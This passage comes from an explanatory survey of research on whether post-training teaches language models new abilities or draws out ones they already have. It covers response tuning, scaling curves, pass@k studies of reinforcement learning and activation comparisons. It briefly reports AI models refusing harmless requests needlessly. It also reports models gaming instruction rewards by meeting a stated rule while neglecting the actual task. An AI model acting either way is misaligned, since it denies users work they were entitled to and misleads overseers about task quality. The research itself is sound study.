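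Response tuning produced most of the improvement that full instruction tuning did. Hewitt and colleagues checked two ways information about requests could have reached the model. The training format labelled the response as the assistant's, and the test format labelled the request as the user's, words that a base model may associate with answering. Replacing the labels with the letters A and B lowered the win rate only from 43.3% to 41.8%. Some responses also begin by restating the question, which would let a model learn how requests map to responses. After GPT-4 found and rewrote 99 such responses, OLMo-7B's win rate was 43.3%, almost the same as before.

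An, Kim and Kim found much the same in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, which used newer models and larger sets of responses, including 52,000 from Alpaca. Human raters accepted an average, across three sets, of 84% of the responses by a response-tuned Gemma-2-2B and 90% of those by Gemma-2-9B. The two models won 38% and 40% of comparisons against copies tuned on full instruction-response pairs. The larger model had also trained on about four times as much text, so the better result could come from its size or its longer pretraining.

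An and colleagues also tested whether response tuning could teach a model when to refuse. They mixed refusals into the training responses, without the harmful requests that had prompted them. The models then refused harmful requests almost as often as models trained on full pairs, although they needed more examples. They didn't refuse noticeably more harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The refusals stated the safety rule behind them, which partly revealed what the user had asked for. But the models still had to recognize which new requests the rule covered, without having seen a harmful request paired with a refusal during tuning.

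### Ranking responses before tuning

If a base model can already match responses to requests, why doesn't it respond? Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it may prefer the right response to other responses and still prefer some other kind of text to all of them. To test this, they drew two independent pairs of requests and responses, $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$, from Alpaca's training set and checked whether

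$$p(y \mid x) > p(y' \mid x)$$

The model passes if it gives the actual response to a request a higher probability than a response to a different request. Random guessing would pass half the time.

The boiler note illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose that after the request for a note to the landlord, a base model assigns a probability of $10^{-20}$ to another writing exercise, $10^{-60}$ to a suitable note and $10^{-75}$ to a recipe for tiramisu. The model passes the test because the note is more probable than the recipe, but it will hardly ever write the note because the exercise is far more probable than either. Now suppose response tuning makes all assistant-like text more probable, and multiplies the probabilities of the note and the recipe by $10^{45}$. The note's probability rises to $10^{-15}$, above that of the exercise, while the recipe's reaches only $10^{-30}$. The model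 now writes the note, although the tuning never connected it with the request.

The untuned Llama-2-7B passed the test 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo-7B the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Tuning therefore did not improve this ability, yet it turned models that almost never gave a satisfactory answer into ones that usually did. Of the four abilities needed to follow a request, the models seem to have had the mapping from requests to responses before tuning but lacked the disposition to respond.

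The ranking test is easy, though, because the wrong response usually concerns a different subject. A model can prefer a note about heating to a recipe just because the word "boiler" makes words about heating more likely, without distinguishing a request to write a note from a request to shorten one. The test also compares the probabilities of whole responses, and short texts tend to be more probable than long ones, which may explain some of the failures by both versions. Response tuning is better evidence for the finer parts of the mapping, because a judge or human rater would normally mark down a model that performed the wrong task on the right subject.

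A more recent experiment found a similar split in a different skill, entity tracking, which means following where people and objects are as a story proceeds. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) measured this skill in base and tuned versions of OLMo 2. Instruction tuning raised accuracy on open-ended questions by up to 52.4 percentage points. It did not improve scores on an implicit measure of the same skill, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Tuning evidently made it easier for the models to express what they could already track.

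### One narrow task, or three rules

Response tuning still shows a model the full range of an assistant's responses. Hewitt and colleagues removed that range in their single-task experiments. They trained models on 374 to 1,000 pairs from one kind of task, such as poem titles and their poems, and then tested the models on general requests.

When asked how the US states got their names, a model trained only on maths problems still explained it, and the model trained on poems answered in ordinary prose. But the maths model often ended answers on unrelated subjects with four hash marks and a number, as the solutions in its training set do. Its answers looked more like those solutions when the request was closer to a maths problem.

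Chess was the exception, as the model trained on it responded to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because nearly all games start with one of a few moves. A model can learn to begin with one of these moves whatever the request, and the rest of a game then follows naturally.

Apart from chess, the single-task models' win rates ranged from about a quarter to 70% of what response tuning achieved on the same base model. The single-task models had seen hundreds of instruction-response pairs and the response-tuned models had seen none, so training on varied responses helped more than practice in answering one kind of request. This supports the view that tuning mainly teaches what an assistant's text looks like. It is also consistent with the multitask experiments' finding that variety in the tuning data matters, even if that variety works partly through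 the responses.

For the last experiment, Hewitt and colleagues wrote the change in probabilities by hand. If $w$ is a possible next token and $c$ the text so far, they multiplied the base model's probability by one derived from their rules:

$$p(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid c)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid c)}{Z(c)}$$

$Z(c)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Each rule gives some tokens a score, and a score of $s$ multiplies a token's probability by $e^s$ before the rescaling. There are three rules:

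- The marker that ends a response gets a score of $15 \times n/250$ after $n$ tokens. After 100 tokens that is 6, which makes stopping about 400 times as likely as it would otherwise be.
- Any token already used in the response gets −1.5, which divides its probability by about 4.5.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score throughout. "I" gets −5 and "should" −6, because the base model tended to use such words to refuse for no good reason. Marks for lists and headings, line breaks and the exclamation mark get +1.

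With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as after the best single-task training. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate, to 10.4% without the rule about stopping, 14.3% without the one about repetition and 16.3% without the fixed scores.

None of the rules depends on what the user asked for, so the connection between request and answer must have come from the base model. The rules only discourage some of its failures, such as rambling, repeating itself and refusing. The researchers tuned the scores by hand on a small set of other requests, so the rules contain some human judgement about what a good response looks like, but fifteen tokens and two simple formulas can't contain instructions for planning a holiday or explaining kickball. The result fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a base model did fairly well with no examples once the program penalized repetition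 and avoided random choices.

### How far the inference goes

These win rates are measured against a weak opponent, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 1,030 examples with no preference training. Nearly matching it shows that response tuning can produce a basic assistant, but is little evidence that it can match a current one. Even against this opponent, a model that wins 24% of comparisons loses about three times as often as it wins. Hewitt and colleagues treat anything above roughly 10% as a sign of reasonable responses, which is a low standard.

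An and colleagues' experiments partly address this objection. Their response-tuned models still won around 40% of the time against models trained on 52,000 pairs with responses written by GPT-4. However, those models were also small and had no preference training.

The remaining gap to 50% is small but appears in every comparison, so training on the requests must help somewhat. An and colleagues tested this with InFoBench, which splits a complicated request into separate requirements and counts how many a response meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after tuning on Alpaca's full pairs and 69% after tuning on the responses alone. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 79% and 74%. In one test, the user wanted exam questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas. It gave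 the right kind of response but missed the details, much as LIMA at first did with structured requests. A base model thus seems to be good at matching a request to the right kind of response but less reliable on the details, which training on pairs improves.

Llama-2-7B may also have seen instructions with responses during pretraining, which would amount to some instruction tuning, but Meta has not said exactly what text the model trained on. For this reason, Hewitt and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B, whose developers did not intentionally put instruction data into its pretraining, and got nearly the same results. Deliberately included instruction data is therefore unlikely to explain the response-tuning result, though ordinary web pages full of questions and answers could have had a similar effect.

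The same test would be harder to interpret on many newer base models. Mid-training now often includes instructions with responses, so a 2025 or 2026 model that answers well after response tuning might have learned to do so from those examples rather than from ordinary text. This doubt already applies to the replications on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

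## Experiments that keep adding post-training

Most of the experiments so far reduce tuning to see how little a model needs, but others keep adding more. If tuning only selects a format, performance should level off after the first few examples. Continued improvement is evidence against this view, but the extra training may be making the model use an existing ability more reliably rather than adding a new one.

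### Accuracy and the number of examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one kind of task at a time, starting with 100 examples and adding more until the data ran out. They had 7,500 school maths problems, 10,000 programming exercises and 2,700 factual questions, 900 of which took more than one step to answer. For instruction following, they used Dolly, which has 15,000 ordinary requests with answers, and 5,000 requests from Conifer that each state many requirements. They tested the models tuned on each of these two datasets on IFEval.

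Accuracy rose roughly as a power law on every task:

$$P = a D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the percentage score, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3-8B on maths, $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$. With 100 examples, the formula gives $19.47 \times 100^{1/7.66} \approx 35.5$. With 1,000 it gives 48.0, close to the 46.5% the team measured, and with all 7,500 it gives 62.4. Each tenfold increase in examples multiplies the predicted score by $10^{1/7.66} \approx 1.35$. The table applies the formula to each of the team's fits for Llama-3-8B.

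| Tuning data | Score with 100 examples | Score with 1,000 examples | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 35.5 | 48.0 | +35% |
| Multi-step questions | 20.9 | 28.1 | +34% |
| Instructions (Conifer) | 45.7 | 55.5 | +21% |
| Instructions (Dolly) | 38.5 | 42.9 | +12% |
| Programming | 33.0 | 36.4 | +10% |

The fits match some results only loosely. On multi-step questions, the model tuned on 1,000 examples actually scored 36%, though that test had only 100 questions. The formula must also fail eventually, since it would put the maths score at 100% after about 280,000 examples. Within the range tested, though, scores show no sign of the early plateau that would occur if tuning only selected a format.

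Each extra example helps less than the one before. On the maths curve, the 900 examples after the first hundred add about 12 points, and the next 6,500 add about 14. The curve can be read as evidence for or against the view that tuning is superficial, because the first hundred examples achieve a lot but scores keep rising as more are added.

These curves are consistent with the finding by Yizhong Wang and colleagues that more than 64 examples per task brought no further benefit. Wang's team tested on held-out tasks, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues tested maths models on maths. More training on a task can keep improving performance on that task without making a model better at unfamiliar requests. The instruction-following runs are more relevant to the question of intent, and their results were weaker. By the fitted curve, going from 100 Dolly examples to 15,000 adds only about ten points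 on IFEval. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that instruction-following scores rose less predictably than reasoning scores. The data may partly explain this, since Dolly's requests seldom contain the kind of requirement that IFEval checks, while Conifer's do.

Throughout, models that did better on a task before tuning also did better after it, and larger models gained more. In the fits for model size, going from 100 to 1,000 maths examples adds about 13 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 15 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

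### Errors of format and errors of reasoning

To find out what the extra examples improved, the team had GPT-4o label the errors in wrong answers from the two Llama 3 models after different amounts of tuning. The labels were wrong format, faulty reasoning and, in maths, arithmetic mistakes, and an answer could have more than one. The required format was to break the problem into smaller questions, answer each in turn and then state the result.

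Format errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and hardly changed after that, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis may hold for style and format but is "at best, an over-simplification" of what tuning does. They add that a judge's preferences can hide the difference, since GPT-4o often preferred the chattier of two maths models even though that model was less accurate.

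The error analysis is good evidence that the later gains aren't about format, but weaker evidence that the model learned to reason. Reasoning errors would fall in the same way if the base model could already solve a problem one time in five and tuning made it reliable. The team also tested a stronger claim than the LIMA paper's, since they took the hypothesis to mean that knowledge comes "entirely" from pretraining and that a few examples saturate performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond by making the level of performance part of the definition.

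### One hundred recent events

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether tuning helps a model use facts from after its pretraining. They collected 100 news events that postdate Llama-3-8B's training data and wrote two questions about each. In one pair, the first question is which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the second is who that artist's father is. The table compares the base model's scores, in percent, with those of a version tuned on the same one-step and multi-step questions as before, which contained none of the new facts.

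| How the model got the fact | Direct question, base | Direct question, tuned | Two-step question, base | Two-step question, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It didn't | 8 | 32 | 12 | 27 |
| Further training on the event | 65 | 81 | 37 | 55 |
| The event in the prompt | 49 | 86 | 34 | 71 |

The researchers take this as a sign that tuning for reasoning prepares a model to absorb and apply new knowledge. The table also contains evidence for elicitation. In the first row, tuning raised the direct score from 8 to 32 without supplying any of the answers, so the tuned model either guessed better or gave answers the base model had learned but failed to produce. In the last row, the base model got only about half the direct questions right even with the event in its prompt, which looks more like a failure to respond to the question than a lack of reasoning.

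The team also tuned the base model on LIMA's general examples and put the event in the prompt. That model correctly answered 58% of the direct questions and 48% of the two-step ones. General chat tuning therefore accounted for 14 of the 37 points between 34% and 71% on two-step questions. The other 23 required training on that question set, which used the same answer format as the test.

### Lambert's objection

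Nathan Lambert, one of the developers of the open chat model Tülu 3, called the hypothesis "wrong" in his 2025 Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, though he accepted much of it. He holds that post-training extracts and amplifies useful behaviour already in the base model. He compares this to Formula 1, where teams start the year with a new chassis and then find most of their speed through changes made during the season. His example is OLMoE Instruct, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between versions while most of its pretraining stayed the same.

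Lambert rejects the inference that post-training must be superficial if it elicits abilities the base model already has. A few thousand examples can greatly change scores on chat benchmarks, but those gains often fail to carry over to harder tasks, and Lambert thinks this is why Meta wouldn't train its chat models on LIMA's data alone. Reinforcement learning on maths problems can also lead a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and do better on a range of tests. Lambert regards this as a change in behaviour, and style as something added on top. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, citing Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), report the criticism more mildly, as a claim that the hypothesis is incomplete.

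The essay also addresses evidence that seems to favour teaching over eliciting. Models trained on OpenMathInstruct 2, a maths dataset, kept improving up to 14.3 million examples. Lambert answers that most of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can do better than millions of worked solutions. The second point is less decisive than it sounds, because in reinforcement learning a model makes several attempts at every problem and gets feedback on each, so a few thousand problems give it far more practice than a few thousand examples.

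Lambert concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new and thinks it safer to assume that the model was exposed to it in pretraining. Raghavendra, on the other side of the debate, likewise concedes in a later summary of the scaling work that many capabilities are hidden in a base model and hard to use, which makes it hard to say whether the model has learned them at all.

### Giving the base model many attempts

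One way to look for a hidden ability is to let the base model try again and again. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over a set of problems. A model with a $p = 0.02$ chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails nearly every single-attempt test, but it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises $p$ to 0.6 would look like a new skill on a single-attempt test but would barely change pass@256.

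Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. They compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. With one attempt the trained models won easily. With tens or hundreds of attempts the untrained models caught up and usually overtook them. These are the percentages of problems solved by Qwen2.5-7B on two maths tests, as training went on:

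| Training | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On AIME24, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. Because so many attempts could produce lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the school maths test GSM8K, the base model correctly answered 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The base model also solved more problems at least once than the trained model did on programming tests, where guessing hardly ever works.

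Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples. The models often produced unformatted or meaningless text, but with enough attempts they also produced well-formed, correct solutions. A low score on one attempt therefore partly reflected the models' tendency to answer badly even when they could solve the problem.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated format from correctness more directly by scoring answers with and without the format the reward required. A short run on a small Qwen chat model raised the share of answers in the required format from 9.2% to 53.3%. The share that were both correct and in that format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%. As in Raghavendra's error counts, format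 improved first and correctness improved more slowly. However, when Lingheng Du and colleagues tested 29 problems that a related model had solved only after reinforcement learning, the version without that training solved every one within 64 attempts.

In contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model given supervised tuning on long solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. They liken this training to instruction tuning with longer responses. So tuning can help a model solve problems that its base model doesn't solve even with repeated sampling, at least when the responses come from a better model. The s1 experiment also used another model's reasoning, so its thousand examples may have taught the model something new as well as activated what it had already learned.

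### Replies, and the state of the dispute

Whether post-training adds new abilities depends largely on what counts as new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) requires a problem that the trained model can solve and the base model can't solve in any number of attempts. It treats every other gain as an improvement in efficiency. Almost no ability would meet this definition if taken literally, because a language model gives practically every string of text some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, and their argument relies on the fact that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts. The disagreement is about how rare a success can be before we stop saying that the model has the ability.

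In the best-known reply, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that prolonged reinforcement learning does extend the range of problems a model can solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes their recipe as more training steps on a wider range of tasks, with periodic resets of the reference model that limits drift. In its own test of a standard recipe, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19, which is consistent with the findings of Yue's team. That test does not settle whether the prolonged recipe extends the range.

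*KARL* (2026) reports evidence of new ability in agents. After three rounds of training, the best of the agent's two attempts scored higher than the best of sixteen by the model it started from. But sixteen attempts may be too few to show that the ability is new, because the base models in Yue's experiments often needed far more to catch up. The same caution applies to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), which counts up to 32 attempts. In that study, reinforcement learning after supervised tuning raised the score with one attempt and lowered it with 32, whereas the same training applied directly to an unfinished base model raised both. The supervised tuning may therefore cause some of the narrowing that critics attribute to reinforcement learning.

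A more promising argument for new ability is that post-training can teach models to combine skills they already have. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues (2025), which Qu (2026) describes in *Primitives and Paths*, models first learned individual functions such as $f$ and $g$. Reinforcement learning then taught them to compute $f(g(x))$, a combination left out of the earlier training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that practice on steps a model can already do builds chains of reasoning it lacked before.

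Qu proposes that the dispute has no single answer, because the effect of training depends on whether the base model ever produces a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts and whether it can carry out the separate steps. For example, a base model will sometimes write an ordinary boiler note, so training only has to make that more likely. If the tenant wants every sentence to have exactly seven words, the model may be able to write notes and count words but almost never do both at once, so training has to teach the combination. If the note must be in a language the model can barely write, the model needs more data first.

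In Qu's tests on three small models, some models that had mastered every step still failed to improve under reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A modest amount of supervised training on combining the steps fixed this. Because the tasks were artificial, the results are better evidence for the distinction than for how often each case arises in practice. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also concludes that apparently conflicting results often reflect how well the base model already fits the task. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats the question as unresolved.

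### Reinforcement learning on checkable instructions

Programs can check whether a response meets a word limit as easily as they can check a sum, so developers now use the same kind of training for instructions. Much of the improvement on IFEval seems to come from models more reliably meeting requirements they could already meet some of the time. When *VerIF* (2025) gave two instruction-tuned models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt, their scores were over 20% higher than with one attempt.

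Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested whether the training carries over to requirements that were not part of it. They rewarded models for meeting the 25 kinds of requirement in IFEval and 29 new ones, then tested the models on IFBench, which has 58 other kinds, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The table also gives scores on AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares a model's responses to general requests with a reference model's.

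| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| The same model after training on requirements | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base after training on requirements | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 |

Training on more numerous and varied requirements improved performance on unseen ones, as the multitask experiments would suggest. Training on prompts that combined up to five or six requirements also helped, even though the test prompts had at most three. Memorizing a list of rules therefore doesn't fully explain the gains on IFBench. They could still come from making existing skills more dependable, since nearly every requirement is some mixture of counting, copying and formatting.

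The last row shows that a model can have this ability and still be poor at the rest of following a user's intent. The Qwen model went from pretraining to reinforcement learning with no instruction tuning in between. It met unfamiliar requirements more often than Tülu 3 did, yet the judge almost never preferred its responses. Pyatkin and colleagues found that models trained this way tend to prioritize the requirement over the task. For example, when asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, they follow the rule but write a worse recipe.

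*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) attributes this kind of failure to the reward, which a model can earn by meeting the requirement while neglecting the task. Its alternative ties each requirement to one part of a document and also scores the document itself. The paper reports that this reduced the problem. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) addresses the problem by putting reinforcement learning on instructions first, because it can lower human preference scores, and relying on later stages to restore them.

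## Comparing base and tuned models from the inside

The experiments described so far judge models by what they write. With access to a model's weights, researchers can also compare the next-token probabilities and internal activations of its base and tuned versions. These comparisons mostly show that tuning changes little, but a small change can have a large effect.

### Token by token

Before writing the URIAL prompt, Lin and colleagues compared base and tuned models one token at a time:

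1. They gave a request to the tuned model and let it write a full answer, always taking the most probable token.
2. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the tuned model's answer up to that point.
3. They looked up where the tuned model's next token stood in the base model's ranking of all possible tokens.

A position is unshifted if the tuned model's token is the base model's first choice, marginal if it is the second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower, because the base model would then be unlikely to pick it.

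When Llama-2-7B's chat version answered 1,000 requests, an average of 77.7% of its tokens were the base model's first choice and 92.2% were among the base model's top three. In one answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length all matched the base model's first choices. Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with Vicuna, another tuned version of Llama 2, and with Mistral-7B and its tuned version. They report that 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three across the three pairs, slightly below the 7.8% implied by the 92.2% average.

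The shifted tokens were mostly words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot". The difference shrank as the answer went on, and after about five tokens the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five. Lin and colleagues took these results as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

This comparison is good evidence that the facts in the answers come from pretraining. It is weaker evidence about following requests, because the base model only predicts each next token from text the tuned model has already written. Suppose the tuned model starts the boiler note with "Dear Mr Hughes". Any good text predictor would then continue with a letter, so most later tokens would count as agreement. On its own, the base model might have started another writing exercise and never written the letter. One different token at the beginning can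 therefore determine whether the user gets an answer. The difference between the models shrinks later in the answer at least partly because the base model has more text to predict from.

Hewitt and colleagues also object that a small number of changes may still be hard to make. They point out that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which 5% to change, and how, could be very complicated. Their three handwritten rules closed only part of the gap between the base and tuned models, so some of the changes must be simple, but perhaps not all.

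### Swapping the tokens that differ

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) measured how much a few tokens can matter by comparing the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One version, SimpleRL, gave practically the same probabilities as the base model at more than 98% of positions. The other, trained with DAPO, a method that restricts change less, did so at 83%.

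The team then let the base model write solutions to the AIME24 competition problems, but had the trained model choose the token wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount. They also did the reverse.

| Training | Who writes | Tokens swapped per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
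| SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Changing a few dozen tokens was enough to produce or erase the whole gain from SimpleRL. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable to a human reader but led the solution astray. This supports the chess objection, since two models can agree on nearly every token and still perform very differently. The team had to run the trained model at every step to find the tokens that mattered.

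The results also fit the view that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the base model already has. Where the models differed, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time with DAPO and over 90% with SimpleRL. Yue and colleagues had already found that base models could solve most of the problems that trained models solve if given enough attempts.

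However, supervised tuning of the same base model changed the probabilities at many more positions, and throughout the answer. The Qwen team measured differences in another way than Lin and colleagues did, so their percentages aren't comparable, but evidently not all post-training changes only a few positions.

### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning's effect is a change of style. Most of a language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$. The output layer, a matrix $W$, then turns $h$ into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues kept the base model's other layers fixed and trained only an adjustment to the last one:

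$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

Chen and colleagues trained $\Delta W$ to reproduce the chat model's probabilities on about 3,100 questions from four collections, then tested it on other questions from the same collections. The adjusted model processes the text exactly as the base model does and can only choose different words based on what the base model already computes. They call whatever this captures "superficial knowledge", a definition that some have criticized.

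The table gives three percentages in each cell, for the base model, the base model with the adjusted output layer, and the fully tuned model.

| Model | Maths problems solved | Truthful and informative answers | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7 / 14.0 / 23.0 | 34 / 66 / 68 | 66 / 0 / 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6 / 22.6 / 32.4 | 23 / 55 / 71 | 80 / 0 / 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.4 / 27.7 / 44.0 | 33 / 64 / 75 | 92 / 12 / 6 |
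| Qwen 3B | 63.8 / 67.0 / 72.3 | 40 / 65 / 74 | 29 / 0 / 0 |

For the two Llama models together, the output layer accounted for all of the gain in safety, 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in maths. It also eliminated toxic answers, as the full tuning did. In the other models it accounted for less of the maths gain, only about 25% in Mistral and 38% in Qwen. The safety result is also less impressive than it looks, because the tests count only harmful or toxic answers, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

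A question about a bakery order shows what the output layer could and couldn't do. The base model just added up the three prices per dozen. The chat model worked out the cost of each item and reached the correct total, $694. The adjusted model copied this step-by-step approach and got the cost of each item right, but gave the total as $894. In another problem, someone runs three sprints three times a week, and the adjusted model overlooked the second "three". Changing the style improved the reasoning, since writing out the steps gives the model more to work with, but it did not prevent such mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap is in reasoning and combining information from the context.

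They also found that the adjustment removed nearly all the difference from the chat model in roughly the first ten tokens, but not in later tokens. This complicates Lin and colleagues' finding that differences shrink as an answer proceeds. The later differences may be smaller but harder to reproduce.

Much of what the output layer learned transferred to another model. Chen and colleagues built a variant that adjusts the base model's highest token scores and can be attached to any model with the same vocabulary. They trained it on the 7-billion-parameter Llama and attached it to the 13-billion-parameter one. Harmful answers fell from 80% to 0%, truthful and informative answers rose from 23% to 55%, and maths accuracy rose from 6.6% to 16.8%.

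### Instructions inside the base model

If a new output layer can achieve this much, the base model must already compute much of what an assistant needs. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for one part of this, a representation of the instruction. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters at three stages: before tuning, after instruction tuning, and after preference training.

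Some of their instructions call for different answers to the same word. For example, the model may have to give an animal's typical colour or say whether it can fly. The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer, at the last token of the instruction. They then gave the model only the animal's name, with a filler token in place of the instruction, and inserted the recorded activations at that token. This moved the correct answer up the model's ranking in both base and tuned models, especially when they inserted activations from two layers at once. A base model therefore forms a summary of the instruction before it reads the animal's name, and that summary can guide its answer.

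A simple classifier could also use a model's activations to identify which of the instructions was in the prompt, with over 98% accuracy both before and after tuning. This is weaker evidence, because instructions for different tasks tend to contain different words.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that base models can represent instructions, but that only tuning lets models use those representations to select the right processing in later layers. The second claim is less well supported, because they traced the flow of information only in the smallest models. They also found that early layers treat all instructions alike while later layers differ by task, but this pattern occurs in the base model too. Their tasks were far simpler than most requests, with very short answers and a clear break between the instruction and its input.

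*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) tested whether base models can follow format constraints. The researchers computed a vector that represents a format instruction and added it to a base model's activations as it wrote. Vectors from the tuned version improved the base model's compliance, sometimes more than vectors from the base model itself. The base model could evidently follow a constraint when given a clear internal signal for it, but the tuned model produced a better signal. This would help explain why An and colleagues' response-tuned models gave the right kind of answer but missed details of the request.

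### What tuning keeps and what it changes

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned versions of several models in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. To find where the models store facts, they took the activations from a true statement, inserted them one at a time while the model read a false one, and noted which insertions made it judge the false statement true. Tuning barely changed the important locations or the direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. Adding the base model's version of that direction changed a tuned model's judgements about as effectively as adding the tuned model's own.

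The results for refusal were different, and they suggest that the effect of tuning depends on how it is done. When Hongzhe Du's team added Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own refusal direction to its activations, the model refused every harmless request they tried. With the base model's refusal direction, it refused only 8%. Another tuned version of the same base model refused 85% with the base model's direction.

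This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that a new output layer alone was enough to make Llama 2 safe. But a base model may recognise a harmful request without being disposed to refuse it. An output layer can connect recognition to refusal, while full tuning may make that connection in earlier layers.

Hongzhe Du and colleagues left instruction following itself to future work, partly because they found it hard to define. Other teams have examined related behaviour:

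- Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, studied what happens when a prompt contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. In three model families, tuned models were much more likely than base models to reject a false claim stated briefly, but not when a coherent passage supported it. Tuning had preserved the mechanism that resolves the conflict and had not built a new one.
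- *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found more change. It examined five maths tasks, because earlier work had paid too little attention to tasks on which tuning improves performance. New circuits appeared during tuning, mostly through changed connections between components.
- *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) found that tuned models process repeated items differently from base models. It also cites work by Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that tuning makes parts of the model pick up relationships relevant to the instruction.

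The maths result is a warning that researchers who study only things a base model already does well are likely to find that tuning reuses old mechanisms. But training on one maths task is quite unlike general instruction tuning, which may require fewer new circuits.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, searched for differences between Gemma 2 2B and its chat version without choosing a task first. They trained a separate network to describe both models' activations using a common set of features, then looked for features only the chat model used. An earlier form of the method had wrongly classed many shared features as specific to the chat model. After correcting for this, they still found chat-only features for refusal, false statements by the user, the requested length of a response and information missing from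 a request. The last of these might help a model notice what a user has left unsaid.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. This fits the idea that tuning largely teaches a model to recognise when it should act as an assistant. But Minder and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish a feature that tuning created from one the base model already had and used in other situations.

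### Tracing a behaviour to its cause

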